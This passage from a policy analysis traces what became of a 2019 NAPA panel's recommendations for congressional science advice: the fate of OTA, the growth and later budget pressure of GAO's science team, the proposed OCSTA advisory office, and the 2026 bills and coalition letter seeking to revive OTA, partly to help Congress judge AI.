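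This makes the low grade for viability harder to justify. The panel based it largely on OTA's history, including the failed attempts to revive it and the complaint that Congress could do without its reports. But the agency on the scorecard would have served every member and written shorter reports, two changes that OTA's critics had asked for. It might have won more support than OTA did. The panel also made no judgment on OTA's record, and McCord told the hearing that he would not want to present the report as authoritative on whether OTA had succeeded or failed.

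McCord's most practical argument was that Congress could start small and move toward a full OTA later if needed. This would be quicker and would avoid the risk of working for years on a grander plan and ending up with nothing. Congress could reconsider at the review planned after 24 months.

Waiting could make a new agency harder to justify, because a revived OTA looks more like duplication as GAO takes on more of OTA's work. CRS had already cited GAO's earlier growth as the reason the panel did not evaluate reviving OTA. Persons, however, said there was plenty of work for both and that GAO would coordinate with a revived OTA, as it had with the original.

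Several of the panel's critics also wanted existing bodies to work alongside a new one. Graves and Schuman proposed that GAO continue most of OTA's original mission, concentrating on federal programs and spending. They also proposed that Congress give GAO's science team more independence by law, and that a new, narrower Technology Assessment Service do horizon scanning and study emerging technologies. Peter Blair favored a modernized OTA working with GAO, CRS and the National Academies.

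Graves and Schuman's plan is closer to the panel's "new agency" than to the OTA that closed in 1995. They wanted to change how the board worked to give the director more power. Like the panel, they wanted Congress to expand GAO's team and create a small body to look ahead. The main difference is that their new body would have had analysts to do its own studies, while OCSTA would mostly have helped Congress use studies by others.

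## What did Congress do with the recommendations?

Congress paid for GAO's science team to keep growing, as it had begun to do before the panel reported. Congress has not created the Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor (OCSTA), and OTA remains closed.

### The 2019 spending bill

The two chambers took opposite positions on OTA while the panel was still at work. The House passed a spending bill for fiscal 2020 with $6 million to restart the agency. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Fiscal Year 2020 Bill At-a-Glance* described this as initial funding under OTA's existing authorization, so Congress would not have needed a new law. Senate appropriators gave OTA nothing. Thomas reported that they were waiting for the NAPA report, though they funded the growth of GAO's science team without waiting for it.

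At an event for the report's release, Takano's aide Yuri Beckelman said this was the "closest we've ever been" to restoring OTA. Support in the House was probably weaker than its vote suggests. At the science committee's hearing two weeks later, only a few members seemed committed to a full revival, according to *OTA Revival Hits A Wall*.

The final act had no money for OTA, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO got $630 million. Negotiators cited the NAPA report twice in Congress' *Division E* (2019), the statement that explains the act, but neither passage mentions OTA. They first noted the gaps NAPA had identified and promised that the appropriations committees and others would "continue to evaluate the recommendations." Later they told GAO that its funding would allow it to do more on science and technology, and cited the panel's advice that GAO concentrate on technology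 assessments and shorter studies, reach out more to scientists and coordinate better with CRS.

The report may have helped to defeat the $6 million for OTA, since the Senate's appropriators had been waiting for its findings, which supported their position. But they had left OTA out of their bill before they saw the report, and they might have opposed the money anyway. The report had less to do with GAO's growth, which Congress and GAO had planned before the panel finished.

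Negotiators also changed one recommendation when they adopted it. The panel had asked for a team that would do no audits. The negotiators instead encouraged GAO to assign a specific number of experts "to work exclusively on" its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), and attributed the idea to NAPA. Under this wording, an expert could work full time at STAA and still spend much of the year auditing.

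CRS received less attention. The act gave it $120.5 million, plus $8.8 million for its computer services through the Library of Congress's main account. The statement's only instruction under CRS's heading was about seminars for congressional staff on law and the legislative process. The statement did not address the panel's request for more quick answers and consultation on science.

### What GAO's science team has produced

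STAA had 49 people at its creation and more than 70 by December 2019. For fiscal 2021, GAO requested $76 million more than it had received the year before, and planned to use most of the added staff to strengthen STAA. The team later grew to over 100 full-time staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. This was more than double its original size but short of the 140 that GAO had in mind.

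The team's output has risen too. GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), listed 44 technology assessments since 2019 in her April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Some were unfinished, such as studies of hydrogen energy and water quality sensors, so the rate is at most about six a year. That is up from about one a year between 2002 and 2019, but still well below OTA's rate. GAO has also kept including policy options in its assessments.

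Eight of the 44 titles are about AI. Five deal with its use in a particular field: drug development, medical diagnostics, medical services, natural hazard modeling and cybersecurity. The other three are about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They cover its commercial development, the techniques and data used to build it, and its effects on people and the environment. GAO published the study of those effects in 2025.

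GAO also publishes Science & Tech Spotlights, which are two-page summaries of complex subjects. The panel had wanted something more substantial, like the British Parliament's POSTnotes. A Spotlight may help a staffer prepare quickly for a hearing, but it is closer in length to the overviews CRS already supplied than to the short policy studies the panel found missing.

In 2025 GAO began publishing trend papers on emerging technologies. The first covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered neural implants for human augmentation, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital debris. These papers are the closest GAO has come to the annual horizon scan that the panel wanted from OCSTA. But they took more than five years to appear, and each covers only three of the many technologies that might be coming.

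GAO has also made more effort to reach congressional staff. It holds weekly information sessions on appropriations law and on science and technology in a House office building, and it hosted 14 events over the previous year on subjects including quantum technology and data privacy in AI. These sessions address the panel's concern about absorptive capacity more directly than another long report would, but they can help only staff who have time to attend.

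The panel did not cause all these changes. GAO released its draft handbook on assessment methods only three weeks after the panel's report, so it must have begun the work earlier. The trend papers also built on the foresight center that GAO had before the study. Congress's current arrangement most resembles the option of strengthening GAO and CRS alone, although the evidence of strengthening comes mostly from GAO.

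### GAO's budget and leadership

GAO's budget has since stopped growing. GAO expected to lose 126 employees in fiscal 2025 because Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which largely holds spending at the previous year's level. In June 2025, Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, warned appropriators that a much deeper cut proposed for fiscal 2026 would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, or 63 percent of the workforce. He added that it would undo Congress's own effort to build up its scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported.

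Congress did not make that cut, but it gave GAO no increase either. Dodaro retired in 2025, leaving Brown as acting head. The figures in her testimony show the agency shrinking even if it gets all the money it has requested:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Full-time-equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $811.9 million | 3,556 |
| 2026 (enacted) | $811.9 million | 3,353 |
| 2027 (requested) | $860.1 million | 3,210 |

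Brown attributed the smaller workforce to several years of rising pay and benefit costs on a flat budget. GAO has requested a $48 million increase in its appropriation, but it expects to have $41 million less from other sources, such as fees and supplemental funds.

GAO may not get even that, because in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill that would cut the agency's funding by 25 percent. In November, Senate Republicans released a draft that would instead give GAO the $860 million it requested (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Republicans are also trying to confirm a permanent head of GAO before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

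The dispute is over federal spending and has little to do with science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of violating budget laws, and the White House budget office has answered that an agency of Congress has no authority over the administration. The House bill would also stop GAO's head from suing over money the president withholds, unless Congress specifically authorized the suit. Brown named emerging science and technology as one of GAO's five priorities for fiscal 2027, which may give STAA some protection, but sparing one team would be difficult if GAO lost a quarter of its budget.

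Placing technology assessment inside GAO has exposed it to disputes over the agency's other work, a risk the panel did not anticipate when it rated the option of strengthening GAO and CRS highly for viability. GAO's science work now faces cuts because of its auditors' work. A separate agency would probably have avoided that dispute, though it might have lost its funding for another reason, as OTA did. GAO has so far had enough support to avoid the deepest cuts.

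### A new attempt to create OCSTA

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had established to study how biotechnology affects national security, took up the panel's proposal for an advisory office. In a fact sheet, *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), the commission proposed an office with the same name as the panel's, cited NAPA's recommendation, and pointed out that Congress still had no central hub to coordinate technical help. The commission was then looking for members to introduce the bill in both chambers.

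The commission also complained that Congress had spent less and less on scientific advice over the past three decades. That fairly describes what happened to OTA but leaves out STAA's growth after 2019.

The panel wanted an eminent figure as advisor, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill would have the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore choose from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The deputy would have to come from the other agency. An insider would know where to send a member's question and might find it easier to get the two agencies to cooperate, but would probably have less standing with outside scientists.

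The advisor would serve a renewable five-year term, but either chamber alone could end it early by resolution. A new majority in one chamber could therefore remove an advisor it disliked. This version offers little of the political protection that the panel's critics wanted.

Any member could request an assessment from the office, which would also hold monthly briefings and keep a database of science fellowships and candidates. The draft does not include a budget, or the annual horizon scan and coordinating council that the panel recommended.

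Several of the panel's other recommendations depended on OCSTA. The coordinating council, as the panel proposed it, needs an advisor to chair it. Committees can hire their own science advisors without OCSTA, but the commission's bill would have the office help them find candidates, who would work for the committees.

Congress never set up the arrangement that the 24-month review was supposed to evaluate. The commission's bill would put the advisory office into law, as the panel recommended, but would leave out most of the panel's other recommendations.

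### The campaign to revive OTA

Members who preferred OTA kept trying to bring it back. On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. His fellow sponsors were Democrats Beyer, Casten and Foster and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Will (2026) noted in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance.

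The new bill is meant to address the old complaint that OTA was slow. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and would also report on emerging trends in science and technology. It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities or industry.

These terms would make the office more useful to a busy member than OTA was. But CRS already gives quick answers, so a two-week service could revive the old complaint about duplication. People who stay for only a year would also have trouble finishing a full technology assessment. The bill doesn't specify the office's funding.

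The sponsors now cite AI as one of their main arguments. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Foster said that AI's rapid effects had made forward-looking, nonpartisan technical advice more important than ever. Takano warned that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future."

In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn wrote that lobbyists for AI companies were drafting bills and offering them to lawmakers. One bill would let the government block an AI model only if the model seemed about to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A member without independent technical help would struggle to judge whether those thresholds were sensible.

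On 19 November a group of policy organizations and scholars asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart OTA. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) lists AI decisions facing Congress, including whether to override state laws and how to control chip exports. The signatories argue that each decision depends on disputed technical facts, such as what AI systems can do and whether safety tests are reliable. They want Congress to fund OTA under the existing statute, possibly as early as December, while considering Takano's reforms separately.

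The $20 million would be less than half of OTA's budget in its last full year, which the signatories put at $48 million in today's dollars. It would be more than three times what the House approved in 2019.

The signatories praised GAO and CRS for useful work but concluded that the "culture, focus, and mission" of both agencies would prevent them from replacing OTA. This was a firmer position than three of the signatories, Graves, Schuman and Laura Manley, took in 2019 and 2020, when they were open to giving GAO a larger role.

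The letter does not discuss GAO's AI assessments individually, so it provides little evidence that they were inadequate. Most of their titles do suggest a different focus, however. For example, a member would not learn from a study of AI in drug development whether a company could evade chip export controls.

AI is a strong reason to give Congress more technical help, but a weaker reason to rebuild OTA as it was. A two-year assessment might describe AI systems that companies had already replaced. Both the new bill and the coalition's letter therefore emphasize providing answers within weeks, although staff would still need time to use them.

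Erica Goldman supports reviving OTA but thinks advocates should worry more about whether members will use it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she argued that OTA earned the trust of both parties but closed because too few members had ever relied on it. Low demand can't be the whole explanation, since Republican leaders also wanted a symbolic cut, but they would have found it harder to choose an agency that more members used regularly.

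Goldman's history also suggests that a bipartisan board would not necessarily protect a new agency. A board can give members of both parties a reason to defend an agency, but it can also bring their disputes into it. By 1977 OTA's founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Some board members had their own aides working at OTA. Its reputation improved after the board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels.

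H.R. 10946 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. That should help, since a Democratic House approved money for OTA in 2019, but OTA stayed closed in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats also controlled both chambers.
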